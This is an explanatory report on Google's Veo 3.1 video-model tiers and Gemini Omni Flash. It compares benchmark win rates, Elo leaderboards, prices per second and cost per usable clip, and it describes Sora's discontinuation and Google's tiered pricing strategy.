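Google DeepMind compared Lite with Fast for the model card of 8 April 2026. Lite's win rate, the share of side-by-side comparisons in which people preferred its clip, was 54.6% over 1,000 text-to-video prompts and 47.2% over 646 image-to-video prompts. Two equally good models would each score 50%.

The card has no margins of error, but anyone can approximate them. If each prompt produced one independent vote and nobody could declare a tie, the 95% interval is:

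win rate ± 1.96 × √(win rate × (1 − win rate) ÷ number of prompts)

That gives 51.5% to 57.7% for text prompts and 43.4% to 51.0% for image prompts. The text interval is entirely above 50%, so Lite did at least as well as Fast on text prompts and probably slightly better. The image interval favours Fast but includes 50%, so it doesn't show a clear difference.

Google DeepMind refers readers to Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) for the method. In those earlier tests, human raters compared clips from two models. The prompts came from MovieGenBench, a public collection from Meta with 1,003 prompts for video and 527 for video with sound, and from VBench I2V, which has 355 image-text pairs. These sets don't combine in any obvious way to give Lite's 646 image prompts, so Google evidently used other material for at least that part of the test, and outsiders can't repeat it.

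The card also omits the number of raters and how many of them judged each prompt. It has no separate scores for sound or motion, whereas Google DeepMind's *Re-designed for greater realism*, a product page with results from October 2025, rates Veo 3.1 separately on prompt following, visual quality, realistic physics and how well the sound matches the picture. In several of those tests, raters watched at 720p with the sound off. They heard sound only when they gave an overall preference, and only if the rival model had sound too. If Google tested Lite the same way, the card's figures include sound but apply only to 720p. The card's comparison also leaves out standard Veo 3.1.

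Lite's card doesn't mention ties, the omission that could change the result. Google let raters express no preference in its tests of Veo 2, and the charts in The Decoder's *Google's Veo 2 outperforms OpenAI's Sora Turbo* include a share for that answer. For an example of how ties affect a win rate, *Parametric Trajectory Distillation for Few-Step Video Generation* (2026), a paper on faster video models, reports 45 wins, 14 ties and 23 losses against a rival method. The win rate is 55% if only outright wins count, 63% if each side gets half of the ties, and 66% if the ties are dropped. Lite could therefore have narrowly beaten Fast on images despite scoring 47.2%. If a tenth of the votes were ties and Google counted only outright wins, Fast would have won 42.8%.

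### What independent voters and reviewers found

The best outside check comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and rates the three tiers separately. Voters see two clips from the same prompt, without the models' names, and pick one. The company converts the votes into Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess on which only the gap between two ratings matters:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap ÷ 400))

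The table gives ratings for clips with sound, with 95% margins and vote counts. The text-to-video figures are from Artificial Analysis' *Text to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as of about May 2026, and the image-to-video figures are from its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)* as of about August.

| Tier | Text-to-video | Image-to-video |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Veo 3.1 | 1,094 ± 9 (6,134 votes) | 1,084 ± 7 (8,428 votes) |
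| Veo 3.1 Fast | 1,089 ± 9 (5,080 votes) | 1,073 ± 6 (14,162 votes) |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 1,075 ± 10 (4,764 votes) | 1,068 ± 7 (7,732 votes) |

The more expensive Veo 3.1 tiers rank higher on both leaderboards, but the gaps are tiny. Standard Veo 3.1 leads Lite by 19 points on text-to-video, so voters would prefer its clip about 53 times in 100. On image-to-video it leads by 16 points, or about 52 times in 100. Most votes compared a Veo tier with another company's model, so these preference rates are largely inferred from how the two tiers did against shared opponents.

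Artificial Analysis' ratings contradict Google's own test on text prompts. Google's 54.6% win rate for Lite over Fast corresponds to a lead of 32 rating points, but Artificial Analysis puts Lite 14 points behind, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points on that gap. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The prompts and judges were different, and the resolution may have been too, since Artificial Analysis tests at 1080p wherever a model offers it, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. On image prompts, both sources put Lite level with Fast or just behind. A buyer can reasonably treat the two tiers as equal to within a few points, and should not count on the lead that Google found for Lite.

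Newer ratings exist only for the two upper tiers. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, an image-to-video board from autumn 2026, standard Veo 3.1 has 1,028 points from 3,499 votes and Fast has 1,017 from 5,042. The company had reset the scale, so these scores can't be compared with the August ones, but the gap is again 11 points and the margins of error overlap. In February, a different pool of voters produced a similar gap. OpenEnvision Lab's *Multimodal Arena*, which copies ratings from the voting site LM Arena, listed standard at 1,395 and Fast at 1,382 for image-to-video.

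One automatic test ranked Fast above standard Veo 3.1, with overall scores of 67.87 and 66.28. *AVGen-Bench* (Zhou, Lai and colleagues, 2026) scored clips with sound on 235 prompts, using specialist programs and Google's Gemini as the judge. The researchers also found weaknesses common to current models, including garbled on-screen text, incoherent speech and wrong musical notes, so every tier may fail to produce a legible slogan or a correct C major scale.

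Curious Refuge, which reviews AI film tools, scored the upper tiers by hand on five criteria. Standard Veo 3.1 averaged 7.2 out of 10 in its *Veo 3.1 (Quality)* review, and Fast averaged 6.9 in its *Veo 3.1 (Fast)* review. Standard scored half a point higher on each of prompt following, motion and cinematic realism, and the two tied on visual fidelity. Fast did slightly better in one shot of liquid in a cup. The reviewers also found that Fast was not much quicker than standard. They gave neither a date nor the number of clips they tested, so their scores are informed opinion and much weaker evidence than thousands of votes.

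### From win rates to money

Two models can each win half of their comparisons while neither makes anything a customer would publish. For a budget, the more useful number is the acceptance rate, the share of clips good enough to keep:

cost per usable clip = price per second × seconds ÷ acceptance rate

An eight-second Lite clip at 720p costs $0.40, so if a team keeps 40% of its clips, each usable clip costs $0.40 ÷ 0.4 = $1.00. At the same length and resolution, a usable clip costs $1.33 from Fast if the team keeps 60%, and $4.00 from standard Veo 3.1 even if it keeps 80%.

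Acceptance rates vary widely in practice. The filmmaker PJ Accetturo needed 300 to 400 Veo 3 generations to get 15 usable clips for an ad for the prediction market Kalshi, according to Michigan Public's *An AI video ad is making a splash* (2025). At that acceptance rate of 4% to 5%, and at current prices for eight seconds of 720p video, a usable clip would cost $64 to $85 on standard Veo 3.1 and $8 to $11 on Lite.

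invideo's *How many AI-generated video ad assets actually get used* (2026) gives a more optimistic picture. The video platform tells customers to expect to use 25% to 40% of their clips, though one of its productions used 1 of 11 and another used all 7. These are a vendor's figures, mostly from rival models, but they are at least counts from finished work. invideo's *AI Filmmaking* describes an animated episode whose makers kept 41 of 164 clips, and then used only about 5 seconds of each 15-second clip. For a team that trims this heavily, cost per usable second is a better measure than cost per usable clip.

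The acceptance rate also depends on what the customer requires. The Markup's *How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos* (2026) covers 36 clips made with four models, including Veo 3.1, each marked pass or fail on six questions. Somebody danced in 97% of the clips, and about 69% were free of problems such as limbs that melted or clothes that changed. None showed the particular dance in the prompt, and more detailed instructions did not help. A customer who needs that exact dance would therefore gain nothing from a lower price per second.

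### How much worse Lite can afford to be

Lite costs less per usable clip than Fast as long as

Lite's price ÷ Lite's acceptance rate < Fast's price ÷ Fast's acceptance rate

Lite costs less per usable clip than Fast only if its acceptance rate, as a share of Fast's, is higher than its price as a share of Fast's. That threshold is one half at 720p and two thirds at 1080p. A team that keeps six Fast clips in ten would have to keep more than three Lite clips in ten at 720p, or more than four at 1080p. Against standard Veo 3.1, the threshold is one eighth at 720p and one fifth at 1080p.

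The win rates offer a partial check on whether Lite could fall that far behind. If raters always prefer a usable clip to an unusable one and otherwise choose at random, the win rate differs from 50% by half the gap between the acceptance rates. With acceptance rates of 40% for Fast and 20% for Lite, Lite would win 40% of comparisons, and Google's results rule out a figure that low even for images. But on difficult work, where the rates might be 4% and 2%, Lite would still win 49%, which a test of this size could not distinguish from 50%. The public evidence is therefore reassuring for easy jobs but inconclusive for hard ones like the Kalshi advertisement.

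The thresholds so far exclude labour. Somebody usually has to watch each clip and decide whether to keep it. If that takes a minute at $30 an hour, it adds $0.50 per clip. An eight-second 720p clip then costs $0.90 on Lite and $1.30 on Fast, so the threshold rises from 50% to 0.90 ÷ 1.30, or about 69%. The next table gives the thresholds for the other cases.

| Lowest acceptance rate at which Lite breaks even, for 8-second clips | Price only | With $0.50 of review per clip |
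|---|---|---|
| As a share of Fast's, 720p | 50% | 69% |
| As a share of Fast's, 1080p | 67% | 78% |
| As a share of standard's, 720p | 12.5% | 24% |
| As a share of standard's, 1080p | 20% | 31% |

The price of a clip matters less as review becomes more expensive. If checking each clip takes four minutes and costs $2.00, Lite would need at least 86% of Fast's acceptance rate at 720p to match Fast's cost per usable clip. A studio where an art director examines every take should therefore care mainly about quality. An app that sends clips straight to its users has no review cost and can use the lower thresholds, but bad clips will still cost it money through things like refunds and repeat requests.

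### Drafting on Lite and finishing on standard Veo 3.1

Many buyers will want to draft on a cheap tier and make the final version on the best one. Artlist, a stock-media company that offers Veo to its customers, recommends this in *Veo 3.1 Variants*, using Fast for early attempts. It also recommends Lite for drafting. Ten eight-second Lite drafts at 720p cost $4.00 and one eight-second final on standard Veo 3.1 at 1080p costs $3.20, for a total of $7.20. Making all eleven clips on standard Veo 3.1 would cost $35.20.

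However, standard Veo 3.1 will not reproduce the chosen draft. Google's *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes a system that starts from random noise and uses a neural network to remove it step by step until a video remains. A new request starts from new noise, and a different model would presumably produce a different clip even from the same noise.

A fixed first frame reduces the problem. The developer can save the opening frame of the best draft and submit it to standard Veo 3.1 with the same prompt, so that the final clip starts with the same subject, setting and composition. A frame from a 720p draft has less than half the pixels of the finished 1080p video, so it works better to prepare a 1080p still before drafting and use it for every draft and the final clip. The model will still generate new movement, timing and voices.

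Setting a clip's first and last frames doesn't control everything between them, either. In *Veo 3.1 Consistency Help*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer who makes videos for a dental clinic complained that Veo 3.1 invented dental tools and changed the shape of teeth during camera moves. The developer had supplied reference images as well as both frames.

The final may also fail, and $7.20 covers only one attempt at it. The ten drafts cost as much as 1.25 finals, so drafting saves money only if it prevents more than 1.25 failed attempts on standard Veo 3.1. A team that needs four attempts without drafts pays $12.80. If drafting cuts that to two attempts, the team pays $10.40, including the drafts.

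It is often better to keep the best Lite draft than to remake it on standard Veo 3.1. If the two tiers were equally good, the best of ten Lite clips would beat a single new clip from standard Veo 3.1 ten times out of eleven, and the leaderboards suggest the tiers are close. Ten Lite clips at 1080p cost $6.40, less than the draft-and-final job. Making the drafts at 720p and enlarging the best one is riskier. PJ Accetturo, who made the Kalshi advertisement, found that enlarging Veo 3 clips with Topaz left faces more garbled. Finishing on standard Veo 3.1 makes most sense when the job needs something Lite lacks, such as 4K, which would bring the total to $8.80.

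### A small blind test on one's own prompts

None of the public tests measured acceptance rates for Lite, and no outsider knows what a particular business will accept. A buyer can measure its own acceptance rate in an afternoon for about $50.

1. **Write down what counts as usable.** Pass-or-fail questions like those The Markup used are easier to apply consistently than marks out of ten. For a shoe shop they might be whether the shoe keeps its shape, whether the hands look normal and whether the logo is readable.
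2. **Choose 20 prompts from real work.** Include difficult ones, and use starting images in the same proportion as the product will.
3. **Make two clips per prompt on each tier.** Keep the length, resolution and sound the same, and keep every clip. With eight-second clips at 720p, 40 from Lite cost $16 and 40 from Fast cost $32. Adding standard Veo 3.1 costs another $128. It is worth logging the waiting times too.
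4. **Hide the source.** Someone who will not be judging should give the files random names and keep the key. Artificial Analysis also adjusts all clips to the same loudness so that no model wins by being louder, and a free audio tool can do this.
5. **Judge each clip alone.** Judges mark every clip as usable or not, in shuffled order, and record how long the job takes, which gives a real figure for review cost. Ideally there is more than one judge. *Reward Lightning* (2026), another paper on faster video generation, used five and went with the majority.
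6. **Then compare pairs.** Judges watch the Lite and Fast clips for the same prompt side by side, with left and right assigned at random, and choose one or call a tie. This helps to separate the tiers if their acceptance rates are similar.
7. **Open the key and do the division.** Divide Lite's acceptance rate by Fast's and compare the result with the threshold for the measured review cost.

If the judges keep 16 of the 40 Lite clips and 20 of the 40 Fast clips, Lite's keep rate is 80% of Fast's. That is above the 69% threshold, so Lite is cheaper: with $0.50 of review per clip, a usable clip costs $2.25 on Lite and $2.60 on Fast.

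With so few clips, however, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 50% to 130%. The same result from 200 clips per tier, at a cost of $240, would narrow the range to between 64% and 100%, which still includes the threshold. A small test can reveal a clearly unsuitable tier, but it can't show which tier is cheaper per usable clip when the ratio is near the threshold. The choice matters least there, because the two cost almost the same per usable clip. The buyer can start with either one, record how many clips people keep, and switch if the results begin to favor the other tier.

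## Comparing Veo 3.1 with Google's newer video model and with rivals

Since November 2026, Gemini Omni Flash, Google's newer model for making and editing video, has been cheaper than Veo 3.1 Fast. It costs about $0.07 per second at 720p, three cents less than Fast and two cents more than Lite. It also makes longer clips in one request than any Veo tier and can revise a finished clip on instruction. For a buyer choosing a Veo tier today, Omni Flash is the first alternative to compare on price. OpenAI's Sora, the best-known alternative in March, is no longer an option.

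### Three versions in four months

Google released Omni Flash to developers as a public preview on 30 June 2026. The model generated 3- to 10-second clips at 720p from a written description or a still image, and developers could then ask for changes in ordinary language. They used it through the Interactions API, a newer part of the Gemini API with its own request format.

Version 1.1 followed on 27 August and was generally available. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) presented it as a set of new creative controls. The model could extend a clip, fill in the motion between a first and a last frame, and produce video at 360p, 720p, 1080p or 4K. Google makes the 1080p and 4K versions by upscaling, which enlarges a smaller picture and fills in detail.

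Version 1.2 came out on 5 November. Nangia (2026) announced 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30% price cut in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*. According to Releasebot's copy of the release notes, Google also doubled the rate limits for paying customers, and the model can keep a character or object consistent across up to six reference images.

Google replaces Omni versions quickly. The preview model lasted about three months, and Google's documentation page, *Gemini Omni Flash*, lists it as shut down. On 3 December, 14 weeks after releasing version 1.1, Google began sending requests for that version to version 1.2. Customers who did nothing got the lower price, but prompts they had tested on one model now run on another, so teams that tuned their prompts carefully should test them again.

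Omni's launch stage also depends on the channel, as Veo's does. Version 1.1 is generally available on the Gemini API, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists it as a preview on Vertex AI, with a code ending in `-preview`. Standard Veo 3.1 and Veo 3.1 Fast are generally available on Vertex AI, but Google has scheduled Veo 3.1 for shutdown on the Gemini API.

### From tokens to a price per second

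Google charges for Omni's video by the token, as it does for text. It assigns a fixed number of tokens to each second of video, so the conversion is simple:

price per second = tokens per second × price per million tokens ÷ 1,000,000

Google counted 5,792 tokens for each second of 720p video from the preview model and charged $17.50 per million tokens, or $0.101 per second. Version 1.2 costs $12 per million tokens, so a second would cost $0.0695 if the token count is the same.

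TrustList's *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), a software directory entry based on Google's price page, lists 5,792 tokens per second for version 1.2, with prices of $0.70 for a 10-second clip and $1.04 for a 15-second clip.

TrustList gives the model's output limit as 65,536 tokens, but a 15-second clip at its reported 5,792 tokens per second would need 86,880. Version 1.1 had a limit of 57,920 tokens on Google Cloud, exactly enough for ten seconds at that rate, so Google counted video against the limit there. Either version 1.2 treats the limit differently or it uses fewer tokens per second than TrustList reports. If it uses fewer tokens, a 15-second clip could cost no more than $0.79. The quoted price of $0.07 per second is safer for budgeting, and the bill for one 15-second clip would show which explanation is right.

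Google charges extra for prompts and uploaded material, at $1.50 per million input tokens. According to TrustList, a request can contain at most 131,072 tokens, so this adds no more than about $0.20 per request.

The other resolutions use different numbers of tokens. TrustList gives prices of $0.023 per second at 360p, $0.104 at 1080p and $0.209 at 4K. At version 1.1's higher token price, the same token counts would cost about $0.03, $0.15 and $0.30 per second. The next table compares these prices with Veo's for video with sound.

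| Price per second | 360p | 720p | 1080p | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni 1.1 Flash, August 2026 | $0.03 | $0.10 | $0.15 | $0.30 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash, November 2026 | $0.023 | $0.07 | $0.104 | $0.209 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite | Not offered | $0.05 | $0.08 | Not offered |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | Not offered | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.30 |
| Standard Veo 3.1 | Not offered | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.60 |

Until November, Omni cost the same as Fast at 720p and 4K and more at 1080p. Version 1.2 is cheaper than Fast by about 30% at 720p and 4K and 13% at 1080p.

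Lite is still the cheapest at 720p. A company that makes 10,000 eight-second clips a month at that resolution would pay $4,000 on Lite, about $5,560 on Omni 1.2 and $8,000 on Fast.

### Length, editing and references

The per-second prices leave out the rules on length, which can reverse the order.

| | Omni 1.2 Flash | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one clip | 3 to 15 seconds | 4, 6 or 8 seconds; only 8 at 1080p or 4K |
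| Longest clip after extension | 30 seconds | 148 seconds on Fast and standard; no extension on Lite |
| Editing by instruction | Yes | No |
| Reference images | Up to six | Up to three on standard, and on Fast according to the Gemini API guide; probably none on Lite |
| First and last frame | Yes, for clips of 3 to 10 seconds | Yes |
| Resolution | 360p, 720p, 1080p and 4K | 720p and 1080p; 4K on Fast and standard |

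Lite is a poor choice for short 1080p clips because Veo's minimum length at that resolution is eight seconds. A four-second clip costs $0.42 on Omni, while Lite's shortest 1080p clip costs $0.64. Google listed the full range of lengths at every resolution for Omni version 1.1. If the same is true of version 1.2, Omni is cheaper than Lite for any 1080p clip of up to six seconds.

| Cost of one clip with sound | Omni 1.2 | Lite | Fast | Standard |
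|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, 720p | $0.28 | $0.20 | $0.40 | $1.60 |
| 8 seconds, 720p | $0.56 | $0.40 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| 4 seconds needed, 1080p | $0.42 | $0.64 | $0.96 | $3.20 |
| 8 seconds, 1080p | $0.83 | $0.64 | $0.96 | $3.20 |
| 8 seconds, 4K | $1.67 | Not offered | $2.40 | $4.80 |
| 15 continuous seconds, 720p | $1.04 | Not offered | $1.50 | $6.00 |

The 15-second prices for Fast and standard Veo 3.1 assume that the clip is an eight-second video with one seven-second extension, and that Google bills only for the seconds the extension adds. Omni makes the whole clip in one request, so there is no join in the middle. Veo has the advantage for clips longer than 30 seconds, which is Omni's limit.

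The larger difference is that Omni can edit a clip. If only the colour of a jacket is wrong, a developer using Omni can ask for that change, while a developer using Veo has to generate a new clip, and the rest of it may turn out worse. Google charges for the output video, so an edit that returns an eight-second clip at 720p should cost the same $0.56 as a new one, plus a little for the input.

An edit is therefore worth buying only if it is more likely to succeed than a fresh attempt. It has to succeed about 1.4 times as often as a fresh attempt on Lite, which costs $0.40. If a team keeps 40% of its Lite clips, at least 56% of its edits have to work. Small corrections to a good clip may well reach that rate, but a clip with the wrong action or camera movement is probably better thrown away.

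Excluding labour, Lite costs less per usable clip than Omni at 720p if its acceptance rate is more than 72% of Omni's. For eight-second clips at 1080p, the threshold is 77%. Both thresholds are higher than Lite's against Fast, so a fairly small advantage in quality would make Omni the better buy.

It is unclear whether Omni has that advantage, because TrustList found no independent test of version 1.2. Google Cloud advertised Omni Flash as having some of the best "price-performance" on the market, but that is a seller's claim, made when the model cost $0.10 per second. A buyer can add Omni to a blind test like the one described earlier. Generating 40 eight-second clips at 720p would cost about $22.

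### Drafting at 360p

Google offers 360p for drafts. According to Atlas Cloud, a reseller of AI models, Google said at the launch of version 1.1 that these drafts cost a third as much as 720p and could be up to 60% faster. At version 1.2's prices, a three-second draft costs $0.07 and an eight-second draft costs $0.18, less than half the price of an eight-second clip from Lite at 720p.

A 360p draft has a quarter of the pixels of 720p video, which is enough to judge whether the model has followed the prompt, but the draft may not resemble the final clip. Segmind's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash*, a test by another reseller, compared clips at all four resolutions. The 360p version was a different take of the scene and drifted further from the others as it ran. The 720p version matched the content of the 1080p and 4K versions, which is consistent with Google upscaling video to produce the two larger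 sizes.

Segmind recommends drafting at 720p for this reason. Using 360p also saved little time in its test, where a five-second clip took 24 seconds at 360p and 34 seconds at 720p. These are single measurements of version 1.1, so they are weak evidence of the usual wait. 4K took about twelve times as long as 720p, or roughly seven minutes.

If version 1.2 behaves the same way, a developer could choose the best 720p draft from Omni and order the same shot at 4K, which is not possible when moving from Lite to standard Veo 3.1. Ten eight-second Omni drafts and one 4K final would cost $7.23, compared with $8.80 for ten Lite drafts and a 4K final on standard Veo 3.1. It would be sensible to test this with one clip first.

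According to Segmind's per-clip cost records, its customers paid about $0.128 per second for 720p video from version 1.1, roughly a quarter more than Google's own price. A quote of 13 cents per second for Omni is probably an outdated reseller price.

### Jobs that still suit Veo

Lite remains the best choice for large numbers of 720p clips that don't need editing, and for eight-second clips at 1080p. It also generates silent 720p video for $0.03 per second on Vertex AI, less than half Omni's price. An app that animates thousands of product photos for muted web pages would have little reason to switch from Lite, apart from its preview status.

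Fast now costs more than Omni for every kind of clip in the table, and even its silent rate of $0.08 at 720p is higher than Omni's price with sound. Its remaining advantages are Google Cloud's promise to keep it running until at least 4 May 2027, the security controls that business customers may need, and extension up to 148 seconds. A company with a working product on Vertex AI could reasonably pay three cents more per second to avoid rewriting its code for a model that Google has replaced twice since June.

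Standard Veo 3.1 costs almost six times as much as Omni at 720p. It has the same guarantees as Fast and is the safer Veo tier for reference images. Otherwise, it is worth paying for only if it produces clearly better clips in a test on the buyer's own prompts. For scenes longer than 30 seconds, Fast offers the same extension feature at a quarter of the price.

Google's Genie 4 does a different job from these models. It has been available since 19 November at about $0.10 per second, and it streams a scene that the user steers with a keyboard. Releasebot lists it as a tool for interactive worlds, so it suits games and simulations better than finished clips.

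### The closing of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, a week before Google released Lite. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that day that the decision covered the phone app, the website and the API. OpenAI had not yet set a timetable. The closure happened in stages, which is partly why accounts of it give different dates.

- **24 March 2026:** OpenAI announced the decision.
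- **26 April 2026:** The app and the website closed.
- **24 September 2026:** OpenAI's scheduled date for closing the API.

The last two dates are from OpenAI's help page *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Consumers had about a month's notice, and developers had six months.

OpenAI attributed the decision to growing demand for computing power. A spokesperson told CBS News, in *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app*, that the Sora team would continue research on simulating the world, to help robots with physical tasks. Axios noted that Sora used a lot of compute when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and CBS News added that the app was losing popularity. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable work. These explanations are compatible, since a product with fewer users is harder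 to justify when it uses scarce chips.

Sora's price for developers had been close to Google's. OpenAI opened Sora 2 to developers in October 2025 at $0.10 per second for 720p video with sound, and $0.30 for the better Sora 2 Pro. If those launch prices lasted until the end, an eight-second clip from Sora 2 cost $0.80, the same as on Veo 3.1 Fast after the April price cut and twice as much as on Lite.

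For developers moving from Sora to Veo 3.1, timing mattered more than price. A developer who stayed with Sora until 24 September and then switched to Veo 3.1 on the Gemini API had only four weeks before the shutdown date Google later listed for those model codes. OpenAI also gave its API customers far more notice than Google gave Veo users.

### Comparing prices from other companies

Buyers who look outside Google will probably consider Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou; Seedance, from TikTok's owner ByteDance; and Runway, from the American company Runway. (One trade article wrongly attributes Seedance to Alibaba.) Google's price cuts don't show that it is cheaper than any of them. A comparison requires each company's own current API price for the same kind of clip, because prices go out of date within months. For example, Omni's price fell by 30% ten weeks after version 1.1 came out.

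Advertised "from" prices are a poor way to compare models because they cover only the cheapest setting, which differs between models. Atlas Cloud has offered H3, a video model from the Chinese company MiniMax, "from $0.02 per second" with 60% off. The discount implies a normal price of $0.05, the same as Lite at 720p with sound. Google could similarly advertise Omni "from" $0.023, its price at 360p, or Lite "from" $0.03, its price for silent video.

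Resellers make the comparison harder still, because their prices can be well above or below the official ones. Segmind charged more than Google for the same Omni clips, while Atlas Cloud's offer for H3 was a temporary discount. A business planning a year of clips should budget at the normal price rather than a discounted one.

An eight-second clip with sound is a convenient unit for comparing companies' prices, because every Veo tier and Omni can make one. At 720p, the clip costs $0.40 on Lite and $0.56 on Omni. At 1080p, it costs $0.64 on Lite and $0.83 on Omni. If a rival sells only five- or ten-second clips, the relevant price is the cost of getting the length the product needs, including any seconds that will be cut. If a rival's price is for silent video, the fair comparison is with the silent rates on Vertex AI.

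A rival's lower price per clip saves money only if enough of its clips are usable. If another company charged $0.30 for an eight-second 720p clip with sound, a quarter less than Lite, and each clip cost $0.50 to review, the rival would need about 89% of Lite's acceptance rate to match Lite's cost per usable clip.

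## What the pricing suggests about Google's developer strategy

Google did not explain why it priced the three tiers as it did, so any account of its strategy is partly guesswork. The prices look most like an attempt to sell different versions to customers with different budgets. Lower running costs probably helped make Lite possible. Sora's closure may have influenced the timing and wording of the launch, but there is little sign that it affected the prices. Google has since kept Lite in its own filmmaking tool while retiring the more expensive Veo tiers, which suggests that Lite is more than a stopgap until Gemini Omni Flash.

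### What Google said and what others added

Google's announcement said that Lite "rounds out the Veo 3.1 model family" and gives developers "flexibility based on needs", and that the price cut for Fast allows more of them to build video into their products. Google promised more news soon, but didn't mention OpenAI or what the models cost to run.

In his "Video's here to stay" post, which TestingCatalog (2026) reproduced, Google's developer lead Logan Kilpatrick named no competitor and gave no reason for the prices. But the phrase reads like a comment on the end of Sora, which OpenAI had announced exactly a week earlier.

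Li began a report on the launch with Sora's exit and wrote that Google was committed to offering video generation. Google itself described a commitment to making video generation "more available to developers", which is weaker evidence that it will stay in the market. According to TestingCatalog, unnamed industry observers thought the launch made Google more competitive.

### Did video become cheaper to make?

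Google may have found a way to generate video with less computing power and passed on the saving. There is a precedent from June 2025, when Google raised the usage limit for the new Veo 3 Fast. Subscribers to its $19.99 plan, who had previously had only a one-time trial of ten clips, got three a day. 9to5Google (2025) reported that the model generated clips twice as fast at the same 720p resolution, and that Google credited "serving optimizations" for being able to offer more of it.

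If Lite takes as long as Fast to generate a clip, any cost saving must come from using fewer or cheaper chips, or from generating more clips at once on the same chips. If Google is doing neither, it is accepting a smaller profit on Lite.

Better evidence comes from Flow, Google's filmmaking tool, where people pay with credits that come with a subscription. Google's Flow notices show that in August 2025 Google cut the price of a Veo 3 Fast clip to zero credits for subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan. On 18 November it posted a notice headed "Heavy Load!". The price rose to 10 credits, according to TestingCatalog (2025), and Google gave Ultra accounts a one-time grant of 2,500 credits. Zero-credit clips returned a week later. Google was evidently adjusting the offer to match its spare computing power.

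In April 2026, Google gave Ultra subscribers a low-priority version of Lite for zero credits. The Decoder's *Google now offers Ultra subscribers video generation with Veo 3.1 Lite* reported that this option would replace low-priority Fast on 10 May. Subscribers could still spend credits on the normal version of Fast.

Google earns nothing extra from a zero-credit clip, so it has a strong reason to make such clips with the model that uses the least computing power, and it chose Lite. Google could also have made the change to get subscribers to spend credits on Fast, but this would have given them little reason to do so, because raters found the two models' clips about equally good.

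A general fall in costs does not easily explain the pattern of price cuts. Standard Veo 3.1 did not get cheaper, whereas the September 2025 cut included the top tier. Fast became 33% cheaper at 720p but only 14% cheaper at 4K, although a more efficient way of running the model should have lowered costs at every resolution.

Google also changes prices for reasons unrelated to running costs. According to Releasebot, Google released Gemini 4 Carbon, a text model, at an introductory price on 10 November and doubled the price three weeks later. Version 1.2 of Omni costs developers 30% less than version 1.1, but in Flow an eight-second 720p clip costs 24 credits instead of 12, according to Google's help page.

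To settle the question, an outsider would need to know what a second of video costs Google to generate, which the price list doesn't show. Suppose, with invented figures, that a second of Fast at 720p cost Google 9 cents before April and 4 cents afterwards. Google's margin would have been 6 cents at both the old 15-cent price and the new 10-cent price, so it would have passed on the entire saving. If the cost had been 4 cents all along, Google would have cut its margin from 11 cents to 6.

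### Charging according to what customers will pay

A seller rarely knows how much each customer is willing to pay. One solution is to offer a cheap version that lacks something customers with larger budgets need, and let customers choose. A hobbyist with an animation app buys the cheap version, while a studio that needs 4K pays for a better one. Economists call this versioning, a form of price discrimination.

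Veo's tiers fit that description well. Lite lacks 4K and video extension on the Gemini API, and these omissions distinguish it from Fast more clearly than its clip quality does. Google left the top tier's price unchanged and made its largest percentage cut to Fast at 720p, where Lite competes with it most directly. The 5-cent cut to Fast at 4K fits less well, because Lite has no 4K option.

On Vertex AI, adding sound costs 2 cents per second on Lite or Fast and 20 cents on standard Veo 3.1. It would cost about 5 cents on standard if its price rose from Fast in the same proportion as that of silent 720p video. Generating sound may cost Google much more on standard, but a simpler explanation is that standard's customers will pay more.

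Lite may also be able to extend clips. In August 2026, Google's help page listed "Extend" among Lite's functions in Flow, at the same 10 credits as a new clip, or 5 for Ultra subscribers. Developers using the API needed Fast or standard to extend a clip. Flow may have used a different method, so this doesn't prove that Google deliberately withheld the feature from Lite in the API. Flow's 4K option is even weaker evidence, because it upscaled finished clips from any model.

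#### Subscribers pay far less than developers

The price gap between developers and subscribers is wider than the gap between some of the tiers. Google's $200 Ultra plan includes 25,000 credits a month, so each credit costs 0.8 cents if the subscriber uses all of them. The table compares the resulting prices for an eight-second 720p clip with the API's prices. Standard Veo 3.1 is called "Quality" in Flow.

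| Model | Credits for an Ultra subscriber | Price in Flow | Price on the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | 5 | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 10 | $0.08 | $0.80 |
| Standard Veo 3.1 | 100 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Omni 1.2 Flash | 24 | $0.19 | $0.56 |

Few subscribers will use every credit, and the plan also includes other things, so Google's income per clip is higher than the figure in the table. Even so, a developer pays up to ten times as much for the same Lite clip. Google can maintain that difference because Flow is designed for manual use, and a company can't easily run its own app on it.

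In Flow, Ultra subscribers pay half as many credits as everyone else for Lite and Fast, but the same 100 credits for the standard model. Google's API discounts also exclude the standard model.

People without a subscription get 50 credits a day, enough for five Lite clips, which would cost a developer $2.00 in total. Google warns that these users may be unable to make videos from about 2 to 5 p.m. UTC, when demand is highest.

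#### The same tiers in text and images

Google sells text and images in much the same way. These are figures from Google's price list of August 2026.

| Product | Cheapest tier | Middle tier | Top tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, per million output tokens | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, $2.50 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, $9.00 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, from $12.00 |
| One image of 1024 × 1024 pixels | Nano Banana 2 Lite, $0.034 | Nano Banana 2, $0.067 | Nano Banana Pro, $0.134 |
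| One second of 720p video with sound | Veo 3.1 Lite, $0.05 | Veo 3.1 Fast, $0.10 | Standard Veo 3.1, $0.40 |

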